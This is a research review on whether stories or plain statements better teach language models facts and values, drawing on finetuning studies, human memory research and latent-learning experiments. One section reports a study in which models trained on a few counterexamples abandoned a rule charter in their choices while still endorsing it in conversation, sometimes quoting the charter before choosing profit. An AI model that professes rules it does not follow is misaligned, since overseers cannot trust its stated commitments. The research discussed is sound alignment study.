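A description of good conduct may compete with examples of different conduct. Meinke and Evans (2023) ran an early test of this in *Tell, Don't Show*. They finetuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 24 demonstrations in which an assistant gave advice about broken objects, such as a chair, but refused to advise on body parts, such as an infected ear. At the same time, they trained it on plain statements that it should answer questions about other body parts, which appeared in none of the demonstrations. The statements were drawn from 200 wordings written by GPT-4.

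Replies in the demonstrations began with "Sure" or "Sorry", so the researchers could measure the effect of the statements from the probabilities of those two words:

Effect = log [p(Sure) / p(Sorry)] with statements − log [p(Sure) / p(Sorry)] without statements

Meinke and Evans reversed the sign for items where the statements called for a refusal. Over 20 runs, the average effect was 0.58, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. They compare this to a rise from 1 to 3 per cent in the chance of "Sure", but by their own formula, an effect of 0.58 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise a 1 per cent chance to only about 1.8 per cent. The statements had a reliable effect, but the model would still nearly always refuse.

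In a second task, the model wrote short profiles of teachers. In the demonstrations, most teachers from European countries were men and most from African countries were women, or the reverse. Plain statements said the opposite about particular countries, and these again shifted the model's answers. The effect was 0.31 in the smallest version of GPT-3 and 0.52 in the largest, which has about 400 times as many parameters. The effects were larger in Llama 2, at 1.46 with 7 billion parameters and 0.99 with 13 billion.

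Word co-occurrence could explain part of this effect, since a statement about teachers in Italy may put "female" near "Italy". Meinke and Evans therefore tried statements that used words like "women" instead of "female". The effect in the largest GPT-3 model fell to 0.35, and it was 0.31 when they kept the original statements but asked about a teacher from the country's capital. The model had apparently learned more about the countries than which words appear together.

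In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a job in which a model decides which of five ships to send on a trading run. It can choose the cheapest ship, or a more expensive one that satisfies a charter of seven rules. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then finetuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest ship also satisfied the charter. When the cheapest ship did not satisfy the charter, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

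The researchers then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples so that the assistant chose profit over the charter. The model's rate of following the charter fell to 13 per cent, but in conversation it still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Examples of the opposite conduct also affected a model trained to seek profit, reducing its rate of choosing profit from 92 to 46 per cent.

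The type of later training also matters. Documents about the charter raised charter-following in a Gemma 4 model by 34 points when followed by finetuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the outcome of its own attempts, and here the rewarded choice was consistent with either motive. When the researchers let the model reason before choosing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefit of constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Their training rewarded harmless behaviour, which supported what the documents had taught.

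### What story form might contribute

Nobody appears to have published a test that gives a model the same principles and reasons as stories in one case and as plain statements in another, with equal amounts of text. Plain statements can include reasons too:

> An AI that learns it will be replaced should help with the handover. Its operators are entitled to replace it, and it has no right to use the secrets it has read in their letters.

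A story can give the same conduct and much the same reason:

> The archive's AI found the order to replace it next to a letter the director would have paid to hide. People had trusted the AI with their mail. It closed the letter and began writing notes for its successor.

Anthropic's results don't show which of these would work better. The experiments with refusals and advice suggest that much of the benefit depends on the reasons a text gives for an action being right. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) used the same formats with different source material. They found that advice chats and stories based on Claude's constitution strengthened models' safeguards, while those based on a handbook without moral content weakened them.

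Baines and colleagues came closest to running the missing test. They finetuned models on examples of only five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules 19 per cent of the time without documents about the charter and 53 per cent with them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 26 and 37 per cent.

The documents included examples of dispatchers applying those two rules. Baines and colleagues replaced these examples with the same number of tokens of general descriptions of models that follow the rules, and the benefit shrank in both models. They give factors of 0.73 for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma but do not make clear whether these are the shares of the benefit lost or kept.

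Models therefore seem to learn something from particular cases that they don't learn from general descriptions. Stories usually present particular cases, so this is the best evidence that something typical of stories helps. The evidence is indirect, though, because an example of a dispatcher choosing a ship also closely resembles the test. A worked example in a manual, without characters, might do just as well as a story. Researchers could check this by writing each decision as a general rule with its reason, as a worked example and as a story, and then testing the models in situations unlike any of them.

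A plot repeated across many stories can also teach a model the wrong lesson. Google DeepMind's generated documents often featured a character who criticized something Gemini had done, then suddenly realized that it was right. The researchers thought this sent a confused signal, so they told the generating model to avoid it. They advise deciding three things before writing each document: which trait it should convey, what Gemini does to show that trait, and how a reader will learn why the action shows it. The reason can come from an observer, Gemini's own explanation or the consequences of the action, so the advice applies equally to reports and stories.

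## How people remember events, facts and stories

Teaching models through stories is appealing partly because people often seem to remember what happened to someone better than a fact from a list. But evidence about how people remember events they lived through may not apply to events they only read about, and a language model is at best comparable to a reader.

### Memory for events and memory for facts

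In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving proposed separating episodic memory, for events in a person's own life, from semantic memory, which he called a "mental thesaurus" of words, concepts and the relations between them. As *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* explains, he also linked each to a different kind of awareness. People recall an event as something that happened to them, but they can know a fact without remembering learning it.

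Some people have lost much of one kind of memory and kept much of the other. In developmental amnesia, early damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, leaves a person with very poor memory for events. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, describe a man called Jon, who suffered this damage as a newborn when his brain was short of oxygen. On one visit to their laboratory, he climbed 171 steps to the street because the lift at the underground station was out of order. By the time he arrived, he had no memory of the climb and was sure he had taken the lift, because he knew he always did.

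In a study of 18 people with the condition, the average IQ was 95, close to the population average of 100. Their average memory score was 61, compared with 108 for similar people without amnesia. They did well on vocabulary tests but badly on a test of everyday memory, which included delivering a message and recalling a story.

Jon, who has amnesia, learns new facts slowly but keeps them fairly well. In one experiment, people without amnesia needed three rounds of study to recall a set of new facts reliably, while Jon could recall only half of them after six. Twelve weeks later, he recalled 17 per cent of the facts from the first session and the others recalled 20 per cent. The gap had narrowed because the others forgot more. Elward and Vargha-Khadem suggest that at first the others could also draw on their memory of the study session, which faded with time.

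Semantic dementia has roughly the opposite effect. People with this disease gradually lose their knowledge of what things are, beginning with less familiar ones. According to *An update on semantic dementia*, they may be able to repeat the word "violin" with no idea what it means, and they fail nonverbal tests of objects' colours, sounds and uses. Yet they remember recent events relatively well, particularly when the test requires little general knowledge. Researchers disagree about how far this extends to patients' memories of their own lives. *Autobiographical memory in semantic dementia* notes that some studies found recent memories better preserved than old ones, while others did not.

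### Why the division isn't sharp

In 1972 Tulving wrote that he referred to episodic and semantic memory as two systems "primarily for the convenience of communication", and he later described episodic memory as a specialized part of a broader semantic system. Everyday memories also mix the two. *How do episodic and semantic memory contribute to episodic foresight* gives the example of someone remembering last winter in Ottawa, with its snow and frozen canal. The memory is of a particular winter, but general knowledge of Canadian winters provides its background.

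Duff, Covington and colleagues (2020) argue in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* that memory for events and memory for facts both need the hippocampus. In an early experiment, researchers tried to teach eight rare words, such as "quotidian", to H.M., who had lost much of both hippocampi in an operation for epilepsy. People without brain damage learned the words in an average of 7.3 trials. H.M. had learned none after 20, and the researchers estimated that he would have needed 335.

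Later studies found that H.M. and others with amnesia could learn some facts. For example, H.M. knew a little about people who had become famous after his operation, although he might recognize a name as famous without knowing whether it belonged to a man or a woman. Researchers often took such results as evidence that semantic memory doesn't depend on the hippocampus. Duff and colleagues object that showing people with amnesia can learn a few facts with great effort doesn't answer the original question, which was whether damage to the hippocampus impairs both kinds of memory.

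They also point out that the usual tests of factual and episodic memory aren't equivalent. A vocabulary test measures knowledge that a person has encountered repeatedly over many years, while an episodic memory test covers something from the same session. People with developmental amnesia also learn slowly when researchers teach them new facts in the laboratory. Brain damage in adulthood may impair knowledge acquired earlier, too. When asked to list everything they knew about common things such as a shirt, adults with amnesia produced about half as many features as other people.

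Jon's wide general knowledge is still hard to explain if fact learning always needs a working hippocampus. Elward and Vargha-Khadem suggest that a young brain can reorganize itself after hippocampal damage in a way an adult brain can't. Overall, the evidence supports two kinds of memory that damage can affect to very different degrees, but it doesn't support two independent stores.

Duff and colleagues report that what people with amnesia do learn is often rigid and hard to use in new situations, unless the training is varied. Similarly, language models that had learned a fact from one repeated statement were much better at stating it than at using it. This similarity concerns varied training and doesn't suggest that stories have any special benefit.

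### Fast and slow learning

People can keep a fact after forgetting how they learned it, so it isn't obvious why the brain needs a separate system for remembering events. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed an answer based on small artificial neural networks in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. In their theory, the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) learns slowly to build up general knowledge, while the hippocampus learns single events quickly.

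To show the benefit of slow learning, they trained a network on facts about living things, such as that a robin can fly. After each example, the training procedure changed every connection weight *w* by a small amount:

Δw = −ε × ∂E/∂w

Here E is the error on the example, ∂E/∂w is how quickly that error rises as the weight increases, and ε is the learning rate, set to 0.1. Because the steps are small and the examples keep changing, adjustments that suit only one example tend to cancel out, while those that suit many add up. After 200 passes through the facts, the network represented plants and animals differently. After 500, it also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish.

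Similar representations let the network apply what it has learned about one thing to another. When the researchers added a sparrow and taught the network only what kind of thing it was, the network also gave the right answers about what sparrows have and can do, wherever the answer was the same for both birds it had already learned about.

But the overlap that makes this possible also makes fast learning risky. The researchers next taught the network that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. When they repeated this by itself, the network learned it fast but began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that couldn't fly. When they mixed it with the old facts, the network learned about penguins more slowly, with hardly any damage to what it had already learned.

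The loss can be even greater for unrelated facts. In an experiment by McCloskey and Cohen, a network learned pairs of words such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel", then learned new partners for the same words, pairing "locomotive" with "banana". It lost almost all the old pairs before it could produce any of the new ones. People who learned two such lists could still recall more than half of the first. A network can avoid this problem by storing each item with as little overlap as possible, but then it can no longer apply what it learned about robins to sparrows.

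McClelland and colleagues propose that the brain gets both benefits by dividing the work:

1. An event produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex.
2. The hippocampus quickly stores a compressed version of that pattern. It uses a small set of neurons that respond to this particular combination of elements, so that similar events interfere little with one another.
3. When part of the pattern occurs again, the hippocampus fills in the rest and restores the pattern in the neocortex.
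4. The hippocampus also reactivates stored patterns during rest and sleep. This replay mixes the new event with other experiences.
5. Each reactivation slightly changes the connections in the neocortex, and what the reactivated patterns have in common gradually becomes general knowledge.

They give the example of someone who watched the first moon landing on television at a family party for a grandfather's 70th birthday. If the person later recalls Neil Armstrong's words in many different settings, the neocortex may eventually store the words but not the party. If each recollection includes the party, the neocortex may store the party too. On this account, memory of a fact lasts longer than memory of the original event when later reactivations leave the event out.

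Damage to the hippocampus should then harm recent memories more than old ones, and researchers usually find that it does. In three experiments, animals even performed better when the damage came longer after learning, as though the memory had meanwhile moved elsewhere. In rats, groups of hippocampal neurons that had been active together during exploration were active together again during sleep. In 1995, however, there was little direct evidence that this replay restored patterns in the neocortex.

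Jon is hard for the theory to explain, because he acquired a great deal of general knowledge with a badly damaged hippocampus. McClelland and colleagues allow for some such learning, because the neocortex changes a little with every experience and could build up often-repeated facts directly. That fits Jon's slow progress in the laboratory, but it is less clear that it can explain his normal vocabulary. The neocortex may also absorb new information quickly when it fits existing knowledge, as Kumaran and McClelland note in *Generalization Through the Recurrent Interaction of Episodic Memories* (2012).

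O'Neill and colleagues finetuned a language model on one fact after another, much like the penguin experiment without the mixing, and this caused similar forgetting. The theory gives a reason to mix new material with old, whether the new material is stories or plain statements.

*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* describes a more recent model of the brain that is even closer to language models. In it, the neocortex learns from replayed events by predicting the next item in each sequence. The resemblance is in this training objective, and ordinary finetuning has no counterpart to the hippocampus, which chooses what to replay.

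### How separate events become general knowledge

In the 1995 theory, people gain general knowledge mainly as the neocortex slowly picks up what many experiences have in common. But they can also connect a few related experiences within a single session. Kumaran and McClelland propose that people do this by combining separate memories when they need an answer.

In an experiment by Zeithamova and Preston, 23 people saw pairs of objects, each pair once. The pairs might include an umbrella with a violin, the violin with a lemon, a ladder with a teapot, and the teapot with a glove. In the test, a person sees the umbrella and has to choose between the lemon and the glove. Both are familiar, and neither has appeared with the umbrella. The lemon is correct because it and the umbrella were both paired with the violin.

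Gradual extraction could produce this answer, but only if the person saw each pair many times rather than once. The umbrella and the lemon were both paired with the violin, so the neocortex might come to represent them similarly.

In Kumaran and McClelland's model, each pair has its own memory, and no memory links the umbrella with the lemon. Activity passes back and forth between the objects and the stored pairs. A simplified count shows why this favours the lemon. At first, each pair gets one point if it contains an object in the question: the umbrella, the lemon or the glove. The pairs then pass their points to the violin or the teapot. The violin receives two points, one from each of its pairs, but the teapot receives only one. Finally, each pair adds the points of its shared object to its own:

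| Stored pair | Points from the question | Points from the shared object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella and violin | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Violin and lemon | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ladder and teapot | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Teapot and glove | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The lemon's pair scores three points to the glove's two. The real model uses graded activity instead of whole points, lets the pairs compete and repeats the exchange many times.

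The participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time for pairs they had seen and 64 per cent for indirect connections, where guessing would give 50. Twelve of the 23 did better than chance on the indirect connections. Those twelve averaged 73 per cent on them, compared with 54 for the others. They also remembered the original pairs somewhat better, at 85 per cent against 77. Kumaran and McClelland simulated the two groups by changing only the strength of the connections for the original pairs, from 1.47 to 1.52.

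Zeithamova and Preston had a different explanation. They found more activity in the hippocampus while people saw the second of two linked pairs if those people later made the connection correctly. They took this as a sign that people were already directly linking the outer objects, such as the umbrella and the lemon. Kumaran and McClelland reply that stronger memories of the pairs could produce both the extra activity and the better answers, so the result doesn't decide between the explanations.

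Balesni and colleagues' two-hop test of language models has much the same structure. But a model that answers directly from its weights has no separate records of the documents to combine, so gradual extraction is the closer comparison for ordinary finetuning.

### The right cue

People may need a suitable cue to recall even a well-stored memory. In *Encoding Specificity and Retrieval Processes in Episodic Memory*, Tulving and Thomson (1973) had people study words paired with weakly related cues, such as "black" with "train". The participants then saw strongly related words, such as "white", and wrote down whatever words came to mind. They often wrote studied words such as "black", but recognized only 24 per cent of these as words they had studied. When given the original cues, such as "train", they recalled 63 per cent of the studied words.

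People could fail to recognize a word in front of them and still recall it from the right cue. Tulving and Thomson concluded that a cue works only if the person stored it as part of the memory, a principle they called encoding specificity. A strong general association, like the one between "white" and "black", isn't enough.

A mention of the bus or the goat might therefore be a better cue for a reader of Mira's story than a direct question about Andoria. Similarly, Jang and colleagues found that the wording just before the answer often determined whether small language models could retrieve a stored fact. But Tulving and Thomson tested whether participants remembered words from a particular study session, and the participants already knew what words like "black" meant.

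### Stories compared with exposition

*Narrative Stories as Mediators for Serial Learning* (Bower and Clark, 1969) is the best-known demonstration that making up stories can help people remember words. Students learned twelve lists of ten unrelated nouns. Some made up a story connecting the words in each list, while others studied in their own way for the same amount of time. Both groups recalled nearly every word just after studying each list. But when recalling all twelve lists at the end, the students who had made up stories remembered 93 per cent of the words, and the others remembered 13 per cent.

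The difference is very large, but it doesn't come from comparing stories with exposition. The students made up stories to connect unrelated words, which takes more thought than reading a story. An explanation that linked the words might also have helped the students remember them.

Mar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts*, provide a more relevant test. They combined 150 results from 37 articles, based on 78 samples and 33,078 people. In every experiment, people read or heard stories and expository texts, and the researchers measured how well they remembered or understood them. The combined measure was Hedges' *g*, which is roughly:

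g = (average score for stories − average score for exposition) / standard deviation

The overall *g* was 0.55 in favour of stories. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average score for a story above about 71 per cent of the scores for exposition. The table shows how the advantage varied:

| Results included | Articles | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37 | 0.55 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
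| Memory | 14 | 0.72 | 0.43 to 1.01 |
| Comprehension | 29 | 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.75 |
| Adults | 19 | 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.77 |
| People aged 16 or under | 18 | 0.67 | 0.33 to 1.01 |
| Spoken test | 6 | 0.92 | 0.59 to 1.26 |
| Written test | 31 | 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.76 |
| Test straight afterwards | 32 | 0.56 | 0.31 to 0.81 |
| Test after a delay | 4 | 0.53 | −0.31 to 1.36 |
| Content not matched | 29 | 0.55 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
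| Content matched | 8 | 0.57 | −0.13 to 1.27 |

None of the differences between these groups was statistically significant. It also made little difference whether people read or listened, or whether the texts were equally difficult. The overall figure stayed between 0.48 and 0.59 when any one study was left out, which is reassuring because one article supplied about three quarters of the participants.

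The last row matters most for comparing forms, because it covers studies in which researchers tried to give the stories and the expository texts the same content. The estimated advantage there was just as large, but the interval includes zero, so the result is compatible with a large benefit from story form and with none. Mar and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the memory studies, where less precise results tended to favour stories more strongly. The true advantage for memory may therefore be smaller than 0.72, although large differences between studies can produce the same pattern.

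Mar and colleagues discuss several reasons why stories might be easier to remember. Stories have a causal structure in which characters have goals, act on them and face the consequences, so each event helps to explain the next. People are also familiar with stories, which they hear from early childhood, and with their usual subjects, such as friendship and conflict. Finally, stories may arouse more emotion, which can strengthen memory.

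Familiarity and causal structure help a reader form a situation model, a mental representation of the people, places and events that a text describes. For example, if someone's friends hold a party without inviting her, a reader can infer that she is hurt. A separate analysis of 38 results found that people were also better at making inferences from stories than from exposition (*g* = 0.36).

These explanations don't carry over easily to language models. A model has trained on huge amounts of exposition as well as fiction, so stories aren't necessarily more familiar to it than exposition. A fact that follows naturally from a plot may be easy for a person to remember, but if Lampinen and colleagues are right, a model will learn little from it because the preceding text already makes it likely.

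Stories don't always help people either. In one study in the analysis, adults averaged 64 per cent on stories and 76 per cent on exposition. In unpublished experiments on science texts by Rudiger and Hinze, readers remembered slightly less when the text had a narrative context, averaging 18 rather than 20 per cent in one group and 46 rather than 53 per cent in another.

Vivid but irrelevant detail is one likely cause of such failures. Harp and Mayer (1998), in *How Seductive Details Do Their Damage*, gave students a passage explaining how lightning forms. When the passage included interesting but irrelevant details, students recalled fewer of its main ideas and thought of fewer solutions to new problems. Mira's goat might distract a reader from the capital in the same way. The ministry stamp is less likely to, because it depends on Copperton being the capital. Mar and colleagues themselves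 warn against forcing all teaching material into story form.

### Learning errors from fiction

People pick up both true and false information from stories. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts from Fiction*, had people read short stories and then take a general knowledge test. Characters in the stories made remarks about the real world that gave the correct answer to a test question, a wrong answer or no answer. Correct remarks led to more right answers, and false remarks led more people to repeat the error.

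Participants often believed they had known the false answers before reading the stories. They remembered the information but forgot its source. Knowing that a text is fiction therefore does little to stop people from absorbing its claims.

Notices that a text was false likewise did little to stop Slocum and colleagues' models from learning plausible errors, though the models trained on far more text about each false fact than the readers saw. Readers may also have good reason to believe a story's background, since novelists usually get the names of oceans and capitals right. But both results suggest that writers of training stories should check incidental facts as carefully as the ones they mean to teach.

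### Recalling a story and using what it taught

Someone who recalls Mira's journey after reading about it doesn't have an episodic memory of the journey, but they may have one of reading the story, perhaps on a train. That memory can help with recall soon afterwards, which may be why people with developmental amnesia do badly on tests that include recalling a story. Later, the reader may still know the plot after forgetting the train, and may know the capital even if they no longer remember the plot.

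Someone who reads a story on a train may later remember the train ride as well as the story. A language model has no similar memory of the occasion, because training on the story leaves no dated record of it. The special features of human memory for events are therefore not a reason to expect stories to work better than plain statements in training.

Although Bower and Clark's students recalled their lists very well, the lists contained nothing to generalize. The studies of stories and exposition are more relevant, but they mostly tested people on texts they had just read. Some questions required inference, which is still much less demanding than using a fact weeks later in an unrelated task.

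People can also generalize from an occasion that they remember poorly. *Retrieval-Based Model Accounts for Striking Profile of Episodic Memory and Generalization* reports four experiments with linked pairs like the umbrella, violin and lemon. People could make the indirect connections even though their memory for the source of the second pair was close to chance. But those with better memory for the sources also made more connections, so the two abilities are related.

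A study could teach people the same facts through stories and through plain statements, with equal study time and supporting detail. Some weeks later, it would test recall with direct questions and generalization with tasks that never mention the texts.

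## Retrieving stored episodes when answering

A model that has only trained on a story about Copperton can't go back and reread it, as a person could, because training changes the model's weights and keeps no copy of the text. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that this is one reason models make poor use of much of what they train on. If they are right, retrieving the original text when answering a question may matter more than whether that text was a story or a plain statement.

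They call the original texts "episodes", but the word covers any single training example, such as a sentence, a list of codes or a walk through a maze. An episode doesn't have to describe an event.

### Learning what isn't needed yet

Latent learning is learning information that doesn't help with the present task but could help with a different one later. The name comes from experiments with rats that Blodgett published in 1929 and Tolman developed further. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored any food or water in it. When the experimenters later put them back in the maze hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right place because they had already learned where the food and water were.

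Damage to the hippocampus impairs latent learning in some experiments but not in others, so episodic memory probably contributes to only some forms of it. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, a fast memory for single events is useful mainly because it protects older knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues propose that such a memory also lets a person or animal recall an experience and use it for a purpose it didn't serve at the time.

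The term "latent learning" has another use in research on language models. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that models improved more when they practised without rewards before receiving them than when they received rewards throughout. That work tests the timing of rewards in mathematics and computer-use tasks, and offers little evidence about how models retrieve facts.

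### Plato taught Aristotle

Lampinen and colleagues sketch the problem using an input *x*, a task cue *t* and the correct output *f*(*x*, *t*). A training example contains all three:

- *x* = "Plato taught Aristotle."
- *t* = "Who did Plato teach?"
- *f*(*x*, *t*) = "Aristotle"

Now take a different cue, *t′* = "Who taught Aristotle?", and an empty input, *x′*. The right answer to *t′* is "Plato" whether or not the prompt contains the sentence, so *f*(*x′*, *t′*) = *f*(*x*, *t′*). The researchers predict these results for a model that has trained on the example and has learned from other examples how to reverse a statement in its prompt:

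| Question | Sentence in the prompt (*x*) | No sentence in the prompt (*x′*) |
|---|---|---|
| "Who did Plato teach?" (*t*) | Right | Right |
| "Who taught Aristotle?" (*t′*) | Right | Usually wrong |

The three right answers show that the model has learned the fact and can reverse it, but it can't do both without the sentence in the prompt. Training rewarded it for answering *t* and never for answering *t′*. Even if the model predicted that *t′* was a likely question, that wouldn't train it to answer. Retrieval makes the task easier by putting *x* back into the prompt, where the model can already reverse the fact.

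By the same reasoning, training on Mira's story gives a model practice in continuing the story. Questions such as which country has Copperton as its capital, or where an Andorian should go for a stamp, remain latent to the extent that predicting the text doesn't require answering them. Rewriting the story as plain statements would change which questions the model practises answering, but most would still be latent.

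The researchers acknowledge that models can sometimes recover latent information from ordinary text, where the input, cue and output overlap and associations between words can supply an answer. They discuss a model trained on two separate facts: the Pangolin chatbot answers in German, and a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When prompted to answer as Latent's AI, the model answered in German. They suggest that a chain of associations may have been enough to produce this answer, and note that success rates in such studies are usually low.

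### Four tests of latent learning

To test the idea, Lampinen and colleagues trained small models from scratch, with and without "oracle retrieval", in which the researchers choose at least one relevant training text and put it in the model's context. They usually added randomly chosen irrelevant texts, for a total of three to seven texts. They included these texts during both training and testing but didn't train the model to predict them, so the models with and without retrieval had the same number of tokens to learn from.

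The first test used 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigned an output symbol to every one of 40 input symbols. Here is a miniature version:

> Codebook 17: a = 7, b = 3, c = 9, d = 2.
> Message in codebook 17: abba. Encoded: 7337.

For each codebook, the model trained on one definition, 64 encoded messages, and 64 texts with both a definition and a message. In some codebooks, the messages never used certain symbols, such as c and d here. So "c = 9" appeared in 65 training texts, but the model never had to encode a c. In the test, it had to encode messages containing only these symbols, with no definition in its prompt.

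Without retrieval, the model could recite the definitions, encode new messages with the practised symbols, and use the unpractised symbols when their definitions were in its prompt, but it scored close to zero on the latent test. With retrieval, it did very well on that test. The failure resembles the gap O'Neill and colleagues found between stating a fact and using it, and ambiguous language could not explain it in this setting.

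The second test was a reversal task with 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented things, such as "dax are fiercer than fep". The training data included all of them in the forward direction and 19,800 of them in reverse ("fep are meeker than dax"). The remaining 200 reversals were the latent test. The model without retrieval again scored close to zero, despite so many examples of reversal, while the model with retrieval generalized very well. Coda-Forno and colleagues likewise found that training a model on thousands of other facts in both directions didn't teach it to reverse a new one.

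The third test used text closer to ordinary prose, in 11,000 short documents about 1,100 invented categories. The documents were adapted from the articles about "gruds" and "abmes" in the earlier comparison of finetuning with prompting. The latent questions required reversing a fact, drawing a conclusion from two facts, or inferring a category's properties when the documents gave only the larger category it belonged to. Each question had 64 options, so guessing would succeed less than 2 per cent of the time.

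This time the model without retrieval did fairly well when associations could reveal the answer, as in the earlier example of eagles and wings. When the researchers chose wrong options with similar associations, both models did worse and retrieval had a clearer, though still modest, advantage.

The last test used mazes again. Each contained 20 objects, and the agent trained on routes to 15 of them. It often passed the other five but never had to go to them. One version of the agent learned by trial and error from images, in 3,072 mazes. Another learned to imitate the best routes from text diagrams, in 100 mazes.

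| Test | Latent task | Trained weights alone | With oracle retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebooks | Encode symbols that appeared only in definitions | Close to zero | Very good |
| Simple reversals | Reverse 200 facts seen in one direction | Close to zero | Very good |
| Categories, strong associations | Reversals and inferences | Fairly good | Fairly good |
| Categories, weaker associations | The same | Worse | Worse, but ahead of weights alone |
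| Mazes | Find objects that were never a target | Low | Clearly better, but far from perfect |

In the mazes, even an agent without retrieval sometimes found the object by wandering. The agent with retrieval still had to plan a long series of moves from what it had seen on another route, which is harder than copying a name or a code.

Two further experiments rule out simple explanations for the benefit. Training on much larger batches of text without retrieval didn't help with the codebooks or the reversals. Retrieving irrelevant texts didn't help with the reversals either, so more varied text in the context wasn't enough.

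### Learning to use a retrieved text

Retrieval helped much less when the training texts gave the model no practice in using one part of a text to complete another. In the reversal task, about an eighth of the training texts contained a fact in both directions. A model can complete the second half of such a text by reading the first:

> Dax are fiercer than fep. Fep are meeker than dax.

When Lampinen and colleagues removed these texts but kept the oracle, accuracy on the latent reversals was only about 12 per cent. In the codebook task, the corresponding texts contained a definition followed by a message. Without them, accuracy on the latent symbols was about 6 per cent. Both models still did well on the familiar tasks, and both had relevant texts in their context throughout training.

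This shows that a relevant text helps a model little if the model hasn't learned to use it. It is less clear why training with retrieved texts didn't teach this. The useful statement may be easy to find when it is in the same short text, but much harder to find among several irrelevant texts. The model can also learn to predict many training answers from its weights, so training does little to reinforce using the retrieved texts.

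The maze results are mixed on this point. The trial-and-error agent normally went to five targets in a row in the same maze, so remembering the earlier part of an episode helped with the later part. With only one target per episode, retrieval no longer helped it reach the latent objects. But retrieval still helped the imitation agent, which trained on single-target routes. The retrieved routes it received were all relevant, which may have made them easier to use.

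The researchers suggest that the shortage of practice within single texts may also explain the modest benefit in the category test, but they didn't test this by adding such practice. The shortage should matter less for large pretrained models, which have already learned to use information in their prompts, as Gemini did with the invented celebrities.

### What the oracle knows

The main limitation of these experiments is that the researchers tell the model which texts are relevant. In the imitation version of the maze task, they selected routes through the same maze that included the target object, and found that the routes also had to start at or near the agent's current position. A real system would have to identify relevant experiences itself. Lampinen and colleagues say they deliberately left out this problem, and that even human memory often fails to recover the right experience when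 needed.

How much the omission matters depends on how closely the question resembles the stored text. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compares an oracle with realistic methods of choosing one relevant example from a pool of 64, using test problems at five distances from their matching examples. At the three nearest distances, a language model that read the full problem statements nearly equaled the oracle. At the two farthest, where a problem and its match used the same algorithm but had dissimilar statements, realistic methods brought little improvement.

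Even when the oracle supplied the right example, the model solved only 17 and 10 per cent of the problems at those distances on the first attempt, compared with 57 to 65 per cent at the nearer ones. A model may have trouble recognizing how a text applies, as well as finding it.

Form could therefore still matter in a system with retrieval. A search for similar wording should easily match "What is the capital of Andoria?" with a plain statement of the fact. It could also find Mira's story, which includes both "capital" and "Andoria", but it would be less likely to find a story that uses neither word. Neither the statement nor Mira's story shares much wording with a question about where to find foreign embassies. To find either text, the system would first have to infer that the question is about the capital, since embassies are usually there.

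### Writing out conclusions or fetching the source

In the earlier comparison, finetuning improved when the training data included inferences that a model had written. This form of data augmentation relies on a model's ability to reason about text in its prompt. A model with retrieval uses the same ability, but only when a question arrives.

| | Writing conclusions beforehand | Fetching the source |
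|---|---|---|
| Cost before use | Generating new text from every source and training on it | Storing and indexing the sources |
| Cost per question | None | A search and a longer prompt |
| What it must get right | Which conclusions people will need | Which source a question concerns |
| Likely failure | Nobody wrote out the conclusion | The search returns the wrong text |

The longer prompts can take substantially more compute to process. In the text-based experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, models with retrieval had contexts four to eight times as long as those of models without it.

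Augmentation avoids this drawback, but someone must guess in advance what will be useful. A writer who foresees reversed questions can add "Copperton is the capital of Andoria" to the training data, but would have to foresee a question about embassies separately. With retrieval, the choice of what is useful can wait until the question is asked, because the source contains what the model needs for either question.

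Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested how far the benefit of augmentation extends. They finetuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7,140 documents from each of two unconnected sets of invented categories, and augmented only the first set by writing out conclusions. On that set, augmentation helped with reversals that the model couldn't work out by another route, probably because the added text contained the statements being tested. On the second set, the augmented model did no better than one with ordinary finetuning.

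The design partly explains that result, since the researchers could have written out conclusions for the second set too. But the result shows that augmentation taught the model particular conclusions, not a general ability to draw them. Each new text would need the same augmentation, which takes a lot of work for a large collection.

Chaudhry and colleagues also tried a third remedy, which keeps no source texts. They used reinforcement learning on 974 prompts about the first set to teach the model to write out relevant facts from its weights before answering. The model could then combine the facts in its reasoning as if they had been in the prompt. On questions that required two facts from the first set, it did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt, and the improvement carried over to the second set.

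Direct reversals, such as naming the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, remained hard. The model recalled the description of one invented celebrity after another and compared each with the question, which works only if it thinks of the right name and remembers the description correctly. The model did better than an ordinary finetuned model, which failed even with 16 attempts, but much worse than a model with the texts in its prompt.

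Retrieval doesn't remove the original weakness either. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* treats answering from a premise in the prompt as a separate problem, because the prompt won't always contain the relevant fact. The two remedies can also be combined by writing out conclusions for the most predictable questions and keeping the sources for the rest.

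### Turning passages into event records

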